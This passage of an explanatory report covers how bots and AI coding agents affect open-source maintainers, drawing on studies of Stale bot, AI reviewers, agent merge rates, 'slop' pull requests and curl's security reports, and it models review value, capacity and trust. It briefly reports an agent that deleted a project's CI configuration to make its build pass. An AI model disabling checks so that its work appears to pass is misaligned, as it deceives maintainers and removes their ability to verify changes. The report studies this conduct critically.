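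In *Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development*, Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues (2023) studied 20 large projects for a year before and a year after the projects adopted Stale bot. They used the same kind of model as the coverage study and compared each measure with the value predicted from the trend before adoption.

| Measure | Compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
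| Pull requests closed without merging | 15% more in the first month, 10% fewer by the end of the year |
| Pull requests merged | 24% fewer by the end of the year |
| Wait for a first review, merged requests | 21% shorter |
| Time to close a request without merging | 22% shorter in the last month |
| Contributors active each month | 14% fewer |

As its users wanted, the bot cleared out old requests in the first months, and rejected requests were closed sooner. Requests that maintainers later merged also got their first review sooner, perhaps because maintainers had a shorter list to search. Following up on each inactive request by hand would have taken time that they could spend on reviews.

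However, there were also fewer merges and fewer active contributors. A project that closes inactive requests faster but attracts fewer people may have less help in the long run. Stale bot's critics had already argued that it only seems to save work, because frustrated contributors leave or submit the same change again, scattering the discussion over several closed requests.

However, the drops are measured against predicted growth. Merges and active contributors were still rising after adoption, only more slowly. Growth in a large project may level off anyway, in which case projecting one good year forward would make any later change look like a loss. The study had no comparison group of similar projects without the bot, and Khatoonabadi and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the bot caused the changes. They point out that some other event is unlikely to have affected most of the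 20 projects in the same month each adopted the bot. A shared motive for adopting it seems more plausible, since maintainers who are falling behind have the most reason to install Stale bot, and falling behind would itself slow merges and discourage contributors.

The requests the bot acted on give stronger grounds for concern. It warned about or closed 6,833 of the 126,378 pull requests resolved in the first year. In all 20 projects, the contributors who submitted these requests had submitted fewer changes before than other contributors. In 19 projects they had waited longer between responses, and in 14 they had added more commits after submitting. The longer waits are partly to be expected, since the bot only acts on inactive requests. But the other differences suggest that many of these requests came from fairly new contributors who had kept working on them and may have been waiting for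 a reviewer. If so, the bot was prompting contributors to act when maintainers needed to respond.

Projects used Stale bot very differently. Solana, a blockchain project, had only 27 open pull requests when it adopted the bot, yet it set a 15-day limit, and the bot posted warnings on about two thirds of open requests each month. The package collection nixpkgs had 2,054 open requests, waited 180 days before a warning, and never let the bot close any. Across the 20 projects, those with larger backlogs did not use the bot more heavily. A short deadline therefore seems to be more a preference than a necessity, and a project can give contributors more time, or check whether it owes them a reply, before it lets the bot close their work.

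### AI reviewers on AI-written changes

Coverage bots and Stale bot post much the same text every time. AI reviewers read the proposed change and comment on suspected bugs, structure and style, so their comments take more effort to assess. Increasingly, AI agents also write the changes under review. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) searched public GitHub records from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for changes that were both written and reviewed by AI. It identified agents by the text that many of them add to their work, such as a line naming Claude as co-author, or by accounts belonging to the agent's maker.

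The researchers found 2.83 million pull requests from identifiable agents, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had received at least one AI review. In most cases the same product, usually GitHub's Copilot, had written and reviewed the change, but in 45,269 cases a different product reviewed it. Agent pull requests with an AI review rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to more than 80,000 in the third. These counts are minimums, because some agents leave no trace and the researchers excluded 1.7 million more candidates, mostly because the only evidence was the name of a branch. The 8.8% applies only to agents they could identify and could be too high or too low for agents in general.

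The median wait for the first review was 1.2 minutes when different products wrote and reviewed the pull request, and 4.7 minutes when the same product did both, mostly because Copilot is slower than some other reviewers and mainly reviews its own work. Amazon Q left an average of eight comments on each pull request it had written, while OpenAI's Codex left about one. CodeRabbit labeled a fifth of its comments on Codex's changes as nitpicks, meaning minor points of style.

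*On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) rated 99.8% of reviewer bots' comments as civil. The bots scored best on conciseness and had more room to improve on relevance and clarity. If that holds generally, AI reviewers have partly addressed the old complaint that bots are verbose, but readers still have to work out which comments matter.

None of this measures human workload. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data contain only reviews by AI, so a pull request may have had three human reviewers or none. Eight comments from Amazon Q could save a maintainer from writing the same remarks or add eight things to check. If the agent that wrote the code fixes every problem before a person looks, the comments might add nothing to that person's work except notifications. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to know who read the comments, how long that took,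 and whether the code improved.

The study of Copilot's reviewer by Xu, Medappa and Tunc comes closer to measuring maintainers' workload because it followed maintainers. Across almost a million pull requests, it compared 689 maintainers who began using the reviewer with others who had not yet done so. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and left about 14% more comments on each. People's own contributions had roughly 14% fewer added lines, which should make each one easier to review. These figures still count activity rather than hours, but they give little sign that the AI reviewer reduced maintainers' work.

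The same study is weaker evidence about agents reviewing each other. AI agents opened only 1.7% of the pull requests in its sample, and most of its "bots" were older programs that follow fixed rules. The study also compared bot requests with all the requests that Copilot did not review, including those from people, so some of the longer merge time it found for bot requests may reflect how maintainers treat bots.

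One way to fill the gap is to count how often a person also reviews an AI-written change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) did this for merged pull requests in open-source AI research projects. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, so most of them still took up a human reviewer's time. The difference disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few heavy users caused it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the rate dropped below 30%. Those projects spend less time on formal review, but it isn't clear from these figures whether their AI reviewers have made that safe.

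## Assessing contributions nobody asked for, from typo bots to coding agents

Maintainers chose most of the bots described so far, but uninvited bots have existed since at least 2012. The early ones sent small changes that were often correct, so the reactions to them show what people object to besides bad code.

### Typo fixes and tool recommendations

In 2012, a bot called Imageoptimiser compressed the images in other people's GitHub projects and opened pull requests with the smaller files. GitHub made clear that such bots were unwelcome. Almaer (2012), in *I for one welcome out GitHub Robot overlords; Embracing a robots.txt solution*, quotes GitHub's Brian Doll explaining why: "I don't want to see 100 of these tomorrow." Doll feared that people would stop wanting to run projects on a site where bots kept accosting them. Almaer found this a weak reason, since a project can accept or reject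 a pull request.

Almaer and Doll disagreed about how much work it takes to turn down an unrequested contribution. Almaer was right that declining a smaller image from a single bot takes a few seconds, but Doll was worried about what happens when there are a hundred bots. Beschastnikh, Lungu and Zhuang sided with Doll in *Accelerating software engineering research adoption with Analysis Bots* and proposed a platform to manage bots' access to projects. Developers would subscribe to the bots they wanted and set what each could do, and the platform would hold back messages that people had found unhelpful before.

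Orthographic Pedant, a typo-fixing bot from September 2015, had no such permission. It searched popular repositories for common misspellings, such as "abudance", and sent corrections. Its developer quotes nine reactions (thoppe, 2015, *Orthographic Pedant*). One recipient called the bot "a d-bag", but the other eight reactions were friendly, and one person asked whether it could check all of an organisation's repositories on request. The developer chose which reactions to quote, so they don't show how most people felt, only that some maintainers liked corrections they hadn't asked for.

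It probably helped that thoppe promised a handwritten reply to anyone who commented on a correction, which gave people someone to complain to. The bot's novelty probably helped too. thoppe set up a repository as a trap for other spell-checking bots and knew of only one other, which didn't last long. thoppe declared Orthographic Pedant itself dead within about eight weeks.

A very similar contribution was less welcome in 2026. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026) describes receiving three pull requests with Claude's corrections to spelling and grammar in code comments. The sender's account had been almost inactive since 2018. Neil calls the changes harmless and correct, but closed all three pull requests without comment. Neil suspected that the sender wanted a busier GitHub profile to show employers, and did not want to set a precedent by rewarding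 that.

Neil concedes that this may have been unreasonable. Each fix was worth merging on its own, because it took a minute to read and slightly improved the text. But anyone can now ask an agent to find projects, find faults in them and send fixes, so a maintainer who accepts three such fixes may well expect thirty more.

Typo fixes require little work from a project after it merges them. In *Sorry to Bother You*, Brown and Parnin tried a more demanding kind of contribution. Their tool-recommender-bot opened 52 pull requests, each of which added Error Prone, a tool that looks for bugs in Java code, to a project that didn't use it. Like a telemarketer, the bot sent every project the same generic message. A project that accepted would have had to keep running the tool and deal with its warnings.

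The recommendations were ineffective, and Brown and Parnin concluded that bots still have to solve the social problems of dealing with people. Wessel and colleagues cite the experiment when discussing the notification workload such bots create. *Motivations, Challenges, Best Practices, and Benefits for Bots and Conversational Agents* (2024), a literature review, says recommendation bots fail because they ignore the social context and interrupt developers' work. It reports that people are more receptive to recommendations that take little effort to act on than to changes a bot pushes at them. With only 52 requests for one tool, the experiment can't show how much of the resistance was to the bot and how much to Error Prone.

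### Merge rates for coding agents

Most studies of how projects receive coding agents use a dataset called AIDev. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, built it by searching GitHub for the traces that agents leave in their work. They found 456,535 pull requests from five agents up to June 2025. They compared the 7,122 agent pull requests in projects with more than 500 stars to about 6,600 pull requests that people had opened in the same projects.

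*AIDev* (2026) describes the later release, which has 932,791 pull requests up to August 2025. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) used 33,596 of these, from projects with more than 100 stars. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) followed 489 Python projects until November 2025 and counted only merged or closed pull requests.

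| Who wrote the change | Merged, Li and colleagues | Merged, Watanabe and colleagues | Merged, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 82.6% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 59.0% | 75.8% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 65.2% | 53.8% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 53.8% | 37.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 43.0% | 69.4% |
| People | 76.8% | no figure | no figure |

The table's columns cover different projects and count differently, so differences from left to right do not necessarily show progress. The first column counts requests that were still open as not merged. Nearly 30% of Copilot's requests were still open, compared with 7% of people's. Among requests with a decision, Copilot's merge rate was 54% and people's was 83%, a large gap but a smaller one than in the first column. The last column leaves out open requests, which accounts for some of Copilot's apparent rise.

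The results also depended on the kind of task. Li and colleagues had a language model sort the requests into eleven types, and found that agents were furthest behind people on new features, bug fixes and performance improvements. On documentation, projects merged 88.6% of Codex's requests and 76.5% of people's. Claude Code's rate was also higher than people's, at 85.7%, but that figure is based on about 14 requests. Li and colleagues suggest that reviewers accept documentation more readily because a mistake in it can't break the program. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues likewise found that agents generally did better on narrow, clearly defined tasks than on those that required a broad understanding of the project.

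Codex opened 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), so a single average for all agents mostly reflects Codex. Weighting Watanabe and colleagues' rates by each agent's number of requests gives about 71% with Codex and 51% without it.

The agent changes that projects did merge seem to have been sound. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with as many from people and found that the agents' changes introduced bugs about as often, or less often. These agents all date from 2025, and current ones write much better code. The larger problem with the merge rates is that they don't show who accepted the changes, and better agents won't solve that.

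### Who did the merging

Half of the Codex pull requests in Watanabe and colleagues' data were merged or closed within 0.02 hours, or 72 seconds. A maintainer who had never seen the change would hardly have had time to receive the notification, let alone review the code. Most likely, the person who gave Codex the task had already looked at the result, or trusted it, and merged it into their own project.

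*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that the submitting account also merged the request in 77.51% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.63% of those from people. Somebody else therefore accepted only about 22% of the merged agent requests.

A high merge rate from such projects says little about uninvited work. Suppose that a share *s* of an agent's requests go to projects whose owners run the agent, and the rest go to strangers. If owners merge a share *a* of what they receive and strangers merge a share *b*, then:

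overall merge rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

With the invented values *s* = 0.9, *a* = 0.85 and *b* = 0.05, the overall merge rate is 77%, about the same as for people in Li and colleagues' data. An agent could therefore match people's merge rate even if strangers rejected 95% of its contributions. If strangers accepted half instead, the overall rate would rise only to 81.5%. Whenever *s* is large, the overall rate depends little on how often strangers accept the agent's contributions.

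Self-merging can also make agents look worse than they are. Devin and Copilot open requests from their own bot accounts, so a person has to merge them, whereas people with the right permissions can merge their own. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance fixes in five repositories, where almost all the agent requests came from Devin. Projects merged 41% of the agents' fixes and 80% of people's, but much of the human figure came from authors merging their own work without anyone else's approval. When only merges by someone other than the author were counted, the rates were similar, at 39% for agents and 35% for people. Projects merged about 95% of the fixes that a third party had approved, whether an agent or a person wrote them.

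GitHub labels each pull request with the author's relationship to the project, but the label isn't reliable enough for researchers to avoid the problem by studying only requests from outsiders. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), even authors labelled as outsiders mostly merged their own requests, which a real outsider has no permission to do. Many insiders look like outsiders because GitHub's public data omits private organisation memberships and individual collaborators' permissions.

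An uninvited agent should be compared with a human stranger, whose contributions are merged less often than those of regular contributors. In the Galaxy project, maintainers merged about 51% of pull requests from external authors and 87% of the rest, according to *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem*. An uninvited agent with a 50% merge rate would look poor beside Li and colleagues' 76.8%, but would be doing about as well as other outsiders in Galaxy.

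Someone who runs an agent can get a better figure from their own records. They know which projects they have no authority over and who merged each request, so they can work out the merge rate for those projects alone. They should count unanswered requests in the total, because a maintainer may have read one without replying.

### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

Researchers can also find unwanted pull requests by looking for those that maintainers have marked as such. Many maintainers call low-value AI-generated contributions "slop", and some put the word in a pull request's title or labels. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories for titles and labels containing "slop" or similar terms, such as "ai spam". They checked the 1,959 matches by hand and removed 173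 in which the term meant something else, leaving 1,786.

The first such request dated from July 2024. The requests remained rare until autumn 2025 and peaked at 342 in May 2026, with nearly as many in each of the next two months. They came from 1,074 authors. One author sent 52, but most sent only one, so blocking repeat offenders would have stopped only some of the requests.

The requests looked ordinary. The median one had a single commit, changed two files and added 33 lines. Raskin and colleagues compared them with a study of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools, in which the median request also had one commit and two changed files. So maintainers can't identify slop by its size, although a few requests were enormous.

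Many of the senders were trying to solve a reported problem, since 66.6% of the requests linked to an issue. Maintainers may have wanted a fix, but not from an unsupervised agent. In 15 cases, a maintainer complained that the sender had taken over an issue that belonged to someone else or was still under discussion.

Only 13.9% of the senders disclosed at the outset that they had used AI, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked, so maintainers who want to know usually have to guess. Few senders (4.1%) protested when their requests were flagged or closed. This is weak evidence that the guesses were right, because someone who sent a request without much thought may not return to argue about it.

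Maintainers closed most of the requests themselves. In total, 97.9% were closed without a merge, typically within about six hours, and only 11 were merged. Maintainers mostly use the label for requests they have decided to reject, so a useful AI-written change would rarely appear in the data. The 97.9% figure is therefore not the rejection rate for all AI-written contributions.

Raskin and colleagues also recorded the reasons maintainers gave, sometimes several for one request. The AI library Hugging Face Transformers and the Python library Click accounted for 745 of the requests, about 42%, so the table also shows the counts without them.

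| Reason the maintainer gave | All projects | Without Transformers and Click |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Change made no sense | 122 | 99 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 79 |
| Change was pointless | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicated an open request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little testing or proof | 67 | 64 |
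| Fix was incorrect | 64 | 56 |

Raskin and colleagues write that maintainers closed most of the requests without giving a reason, but their own count of such closures is 439, only about a quarter of the requests. More than three quarters of these silent closures happened in Transformers and Click. Elsewhere, maintainers usually gave at least a brief explanation. The silence may come from fatigue or from a policy of not engaging, and Neil's three closed typo fixes show that it can also be a deliberate choice.

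Senders have more control over some of these reasons than others. Any person or agent can check for an open duplicate, run the tests and read the project's rules before sending a request. It is harder to tell from outside whether a change is pointless, because that depends on what the maintainers want. Senders have even less control over whether a maintainer thinks the code looks AI-generated, and a maintainer could also think this of code written by a person with a similar style.

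Some requests raised concerns beyond wasted time. In one, the sender removed the project's CI configuration to make the build pass. Raskin and colleagues take this as a sign that nobody was properly controlling the agent.

Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any flagged requests, and half of those had fewer than five. Raskin and colleagues think the problem may be less severe across open source than it seems to the maintainers affected. They may be right, but 76 is a lower bound, because the search could find only projects that used certain words. It would miss maintainers who close such requests without labelling them, and it would count the twelve requests that Apache DataFusion received in one day only if somebody had used one of those words. Deletions hide more cases, and seven requests disappeared from GitHub during the study. However, "slop" became fashionable during the period,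 so some of the growth after mid-2025 may reflect maintainers labelling requests they would previously have closed without comment.

### How large the flood was in 2025

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* measures all contributions, so it doesn't depend on a label. The title compares AI slop to a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers send a server so many requests that it can't serve its real users. Similarly, plausible but poor contributions take up the time maintainers need for good ones.

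To test this, the researchers collected 1.2 million pull requests and 822,000 issues from 294 projects with at least 5,000 stars, covering 2023 to 2025. They removed accounts whose names marked them as bots, so their figures describe work submitted under people's names. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly levels of each measure in 2023 and 2024, then used it to predict 2025 as if nothing had changed. The estimated effect is the difference between the predicted and actual levels.

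| Measure in 2025 | All contributors | One-time contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests opened | 6.80% more than predicted | 5.84% more |
| Share merged | 1.06% lower | 18.18% lower |

The first column shows a small increase of about 520 extra pull requests a week across all 294 projects, fewer than two per project, and a merge rate about one percentage point lower. An average can hide a few projects in serious trouble, but some of the increase may not come from outside contributors. Kibana, Elastic's data-display program, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025. That increase alone equals about a third of the estimated excess, although the model may have predicted part of it.

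One-time contributors, who sent a project exactly one pull request or issue, did much worse. The share of their requests that were merged fell from roughly 50% to 41%. But they accounted for only about 25 of the 520 extra requests a week. Together, these changes suggest that projects received around 50 more unsuccessful requests a week from one-time contributors than they would have otherwise, an increase of about a quarter.

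Contributors who had sent more than one item opened the other 95% of the extra requests, and their merge rate fell by 3.45%. This suggests that few of the extra requests came from people who send one AI-written change and disappear. Some of these repeat contributors may be regulars who work faster with AI. Others may be strangers running agents, since someone who sends a project twelve requests in an afternoon also counts as a repeat contributor.

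The researchers didn't observe whether anyone used AI, and they had no comparison group of projects unaffected by it. Anything else that changed in 2025, such as GitHub's general growth, could have contributed. They did run a useful check by pretending that the change had come in January 2024. This produced no false effect on pull requests but did produce one on issues, so the estimates for issues are less reliable. There were 8.12% fewer issues than predicted, which was surprising anyway. Neil noticed something similar as a maintainer, with outsiders now much more likely to send a pull request than to report a problem.

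The data also stop in December 2025. Agents' share of new pull requests on GitHub more than doubled between March and September 2026, and the slop label peaked in May, so the 6.80% probably understates what projects receive now. The figure is still evidence against the strongest version of the comparison, because most of these projects did not come close to shutting down in the year when the complaints took off. The fall in first-time senders' merges is better evidence of harm, partly because some of those people were genuine newcomers.

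### Vulnerability reports and curl's bug bounty

Security reports are harder to dismiss than pull requests. A maintainer can close a typo fix unread at little risk, but ignoring a vulnerability report could leave users open to attack. Somebody has to investigate each report far enough to tell whether it is real, and bug bounties, which pay for valid reports, give people a reason to submit doubtful ones.

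The curl project had run a bug bounty for six years. As AI-generated reports came in, the number of reports its maintainers had to read to find one real vulnerability rose from about six to twenty or thirty. The project ended the bounty in January 2026.

By October 2026, accurate reports had mostly replaced the invented ones. Ending the payments removed one reason to send guesses. Over the same months, AI tools became much better at finding real bugs, so curl's experience doesn't show how much difference the money made.

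This is a clear improvement for users, because flaws that nobody had noticed can now be fixed, but it doesn't necessarily mean less work for maintainers. They can dismiss an invented report once they recognize it, but a real one needs a fix, a new release and often a public notice, and they may have to coordinate all this in private. Neil describes that effort as substantial, and now judges severity more strictly and sometimes declines to issue a formal notice for minor flaws.

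Accurate reports can also duplicate each other, as they did on the Linux kernel's private security list. The project now directs such reports elsewhere, because keeping them private made little sense when so many people could find the same flaw. The project still accepts AI-assisted contributions, but a person has to take legal responsibility for each one, and a tag has to show that AI helped.

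## Calculating when automated help becomes a burden

Even accurate reports can overwhelm a project, as curl and the Linux kernel found. Whether an agent is helping therefore depends on the share of good contributions, but also on how long each one takes to handle, how many arrive, and whether anyone still reads them. A project has separate thresholds for value, capacity and trust, and can be well within one while far beyond another.

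The calculation depends on how many minutes a maintainer spends on each pull request, which hardly anyone knows. Studies of bots and agents generally record when a pull request opened and closed, but that is a poor measure of the time a maintainer spent on it. All the minutes below are assumptions chosen to keep the sums simple, and are meant to be replaced with the reader's own figures.

### Value

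Handling cost, H, is the maintainer time that one contribution takes, whether or not the project merges it. Let S be the time that a merged contribution saves, meaning the time maintainers would otherwise have spent on the same change. If declined contributions save nothing and p is the merge rate, then:

average gain per contribution = p × S − H

Automated contributions help on average only if the share that gets merged is above H ÷ S, where H is the time maintainers spend handling each contribution and S is the time each merged contribution saves them. If handling takes 10 minutes and a merged contribution saves 15, the break-even merge rate is two thirds.

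Greenkeeper's merge rate was 32% and Dependabot's is about 70%. On these assumptions, each Greenkeeper request would have taken maintainers 5.2 minutes more than it saved, while each Dependabot request would have saved them a net half minute. Over 100 requests, maintainers would have lost almost nine hours with Greenkeeper and saved 50 minutes with Dependabot.

The result depends heavily on the assumed handling time. If a maintainer needs only 2 minutes to look at a version number and a passing test, the break-even merge rate falls to 13% and both bots save considerably more time than they take. If handling takes 20 minutes, no merge rate is high enough to break even, because even a merged request takes 5 minutes more than it saves. One practitioner quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* said of AI-written pull requests that "rejecting them takes more time than just writing the code".

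Merging and declining rarely take the same amount of time. If merging takes M minutes and declining takes R, the break-even rate is R ÷ (S − M + R), provided that merging takes less time than it saves. If merging takes 10 minutes and declining takes 2, the rate is 29%, and Greenkeeper narrowly passes. If declining takes 20 minutes, because the change looks right and somebody has to work out why it isn't, the rate rises to 80%. Obviously bad contributions therefore do much less harm than bad ones that look right.

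S is easy to overestimate. If the maintainers would never have written the code themselves, a contribution that would have taken them an hour saved them no time. Any time they later spend maintaining the merged code should also be subtracted from S. However, the formula counts only maintainers' time, so it leaves out what users gain from a fix and what a newcomer learns from a review.

The same test works for AI reviewers. Baltes and colleagues point out that an AI reviewer's comments add work if checking them takes longer than reviewing the change without the tool.

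### Capacity

A project keeps up only if the number of contributions arriving each week, multiplied by the time each takes to handle, stays below the review time available. Suppose its maintainers have 240 minutes a week and each contribution takes 10 minutes, so they can handle 24. If 30 arrive each week, the backlog grows by six a week.

After a year of this, 312 contributions are waiting, and a new one faces a 13-week wait. If arrivals then drop back to 20 a week, the maintainers can reduce the backlog by only four a week, so clearing it takes another 78 weeks.

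The merge rate doesn't affect whether a project can handle the volume of contributions. At a 70% merge rate, each contribution is worth having under the earlier assumptions, but thirty a week are still more than the project can handle. Five requests a week at Greenkeeper's merge rate would be easy to handle and would waste 26 minutes.

Waiting times become a problem before a project reaches its limit. The simplest queue model assumes that contributions arrive at random moments, that handling times vary widely around their average, and that one reviewer takes them in order, with the review time spread evenly over the week. In that model:

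average weeks from arrival to decision = 1 ÷ (weekly capacity − weekly arrivals)

| Arrivals a week (capacity 24) | Review time in use | Average time to a decision | Average number open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | 0.6 days | 1 |
| 18 | 75% | 1.2 days | 3 |
| 20 | 83% | 1.8 days | 5 |
| 22 | 92% | 3.5 days | 11 |
| 23 | 96% | 7 days | 23 |
| 24 or more | 100% | keeps growing | keeps growing |

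Increasing arrivals by 15%, from 20 to 23, quadruples the wait. A reviewer who is busy half the time can catch up after a burst. At 23 out of 24, the reviewer has almost no spare time, so each burst is still in the queue when the next one comes.

Agents make this worse by sending contributions in batches. If the same twenty arrive in four batches of five, the average time to a decision triples to just over five days. Batches this large do occur. One project covered by the *DDoSing* study received seven security reports within 16 hours. In November 2026, Stenberg received 45 vulnerability reports on curl in one email from an Anthropic scanning service that the project had joined. He filed them over several days to spare the rest of the team.

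*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the company had about 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than comparable changes by the same developers. The company could assign more of its paid staff to review, which a volunteer project usually can't do.

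According to *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026), longtime contributors to Apache DataFusion often wait weeks for a review, which Lamb blames partly on a habit of starting too many things at once. Lamb used to prioritize newcomers when the project needed more people to write code, but now puts known users and earlier contributors first because it is short of reviewers. This is reasonable, but it adds no review time and shifts the wait to newcomers, who need a merged change to become known.

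### Trust

Maintainers can also have time to read contributions and still not read them, because too many of the previous ones were useless. Past that point, they lose the good contributions along with the bad:

useful contributions found = arrivals × share that are useful × share that people read

As another invented example, suppose a project receives twenty contributions a week, half of them useful, and its maintainers read them all. They find ten useful ones. If the volume triples to sixty and half are still useful, but the maintainers now read only a quarter, they find seven or eight useful ones and miss more than twenty, so the project gets less help than before.

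The closest thing to a measurement comes from the company studied by He and colleagues. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. A typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment as before. It looks as if reviewers could give careful attention to only a fixed number of pull requests and approved the rest with little scrutiny.

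But part of the decline was deliberate rather than a result of fatigue, because the company moved much of the reviewing to AI tools and, late in the study, began approving some changes automatically. Reviewers who approved changes without comment may also have read every line. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which suggests that the comments reviewers stopped writing had not been preventing many serious mistakes. However, reversals wouldn't reveal slower damage, such as code that nobody understands.

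Maintainers are more likely to close a stranger's submission unread than to approve it. The fall in one-time contributors' merge rate in 2025 is consistent with this, but could also reflect a fall in quality. In the *DDoSing* study's survey of 229 open-source practitioners, 71% said they would be likely to close submissions without review if they saw red flags such as a drastic rewrite or too many changed files. Some of those submissions would have been good. One mentoring organisation had blocked contributors for the first time in its ten-year history.

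None of this establishes how many contributions it takes for maintainers to lose trust, and no study offers a number that would hold for every project. Many Dependabot users receive hundreds of pull requests and keep merging them, but a few long, wrong security reports can exhaust a small team. The threshold presumably depends on how useful the sender's earlier contributions were and how quickly a reviewer can tell good contributions from bad ones, so each project has to look for its own threshold.

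### Why sensible senders pass all three thresholds

Baltes and colleagues argue that reviewer capacity is a commons, like Hardin's overgrazed pasture. The numbers above make this more concrete. Suppose 22 people each send the example project one contribution a week, and each waits three and a half days for a decision. If one more person joins, everyone waits a week. The newcomer waits one week but adds eleven weeks to other people's waiting, because each of the other 22 contributions now takes half a week longer.

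The sender and the project also need different merge rates for a contribution to be worthwhile. If prompting an agent takes a minute and the sender values a merge as much as 15 minutes of their own time, sending is worthwhile at any merge rate above 7%. The project needs 67%. Between those rates, contributions benefit the sender at the project's expense, and the range widens as generating a change takes less time.

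Contributors also share reviewers' trust. Baltes and colleagues warn contributors that they may lose that trust if they submit unchecked work, but when a stranger sends one such pull request and leaves, it is the next stranger who gets a less careful reading. So when contributions are easy to generate, projects receive more of them, they are less likely to be worth merging, and people become less willing to read any of them. These problems also make each other worse. For example, a change that waits for weeks may conflict with newer code and need rework, so it takes more effort to handle.

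Some senders have further reasons to send more. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 posts by developers on Reddit and Hacker News. The most common topic, in 256 posts, was structural forces such as bug bounties, cost-cutting and the contribution graphs that people show employers. Because the researchers searched for the phrase "AI slop", the posts show how critics explain the problem but can't show how widespread it is.

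The outcome that the commons argument predicts can be avoided. A sender who reads the change, explains it and adds a test that fails without the fix does much of the work that would otherwise fall to the reviewer. But the sender's own interests don't require this extra work, so Baltes and colleagues want projects to demand it.

### Whether better models solve the problem

One objection is that these problems are temporary, and de Icaza's account of SwiftTerm is the best case for it. SwiftTerm used to get bug reports regularly, and its maintainer fixed them on free evenings. Open-source developers usually answered "patches welcome" when someone wanted a change, and mostly expected no patch to come. Now patches do come, and they have improved a lot.

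De Icaza sees each pull request as evidence that somebody ran into a real problem and cared enough to send a fix, which makes it a better guide to what the library needs than the maintainer's wish list. De Icaza has Claude and ChatGPT review each patch before reading it closely, and finds that they catch design flaws and rare side effects that would take hours to trace by hand. If the sender disappears, de Icaza can tidy up an important fix and merge it anyway.

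Every term in the value formula has improved at SwiftTerm. More patches are usable, each one saves an evening's work, and AI review has reduced the effort of handling them. De Icaza doesn't claim that this would work everywhere, and says reviewing this way is a structural challenge for projects where a few core maintainers are already stretched.

Other evidence on AI-assisted review is less encouraging. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people, 82% of whom had used AI for reviewing. Those who used it reported slightly more difficulty with the volume of reviews than those who didn't. Overloaded reviewers may be quicker to try AI, so this doesn't show that the tools made things worse, but it doesn't suggest that they solved the problem either. SwiftTerm may benefit more because its patches come from actual users and are mostly the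 coherent kind that Tunc expected AI review to speed up.

Better models don't remove the capacity limit either. If they halve the handling time to 5 minutes, the example project can manage 48 contributions a week, but the gain disappears once arrivals double. Across GitHub, the number of pull requests that began with an agent's draft grew about sixfold between March and September 2026.

At curl, the workload grew as the quality of security reports improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg reported that security reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15 to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, up from about 5% in mid-2025. Twice as many reports, with three times the share confirmed, means roughly six times as many real flaws to fix. Stenberg expected the year's total to approach 50, but it had reached 81 by November. In October, the group assessing the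 reports had six members, in a role that *curl 8.23.0* describes as unpaid and voluntary.

A correct contribution may also solve a problem that nobody has. Anthropic's scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities to curl in November. The team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one was so wrong that the suggested patch would have created the flaw it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, described real defects. Yet Stenberg notes that AI tools tend to find problems no user has run into, and he is considering leaving the programme if the findings stay this trivial.

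Greater accuracy raises p but not S. If maintainers merge 90% of an agent's fixes (p = 0.9), each merged fix saves them only 5 minutes (S = 5), and handling each submission takes 10 minutes, they lose an average of 5.5 minutes per submission, slightly more than Greenkeeper's 5.2. Differences in S probably explain most of the difference between curl's experience and SwiftTerm's. De Icaza's contributors mostly start from a problem they have had themselves, while a scanner searches the code for anything that could go wrong. Better models make both kinds of contribution more accurate, but a scanner's reports still don't start from a problem the contributor has had.

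### One severe flaw among hundreds of reports

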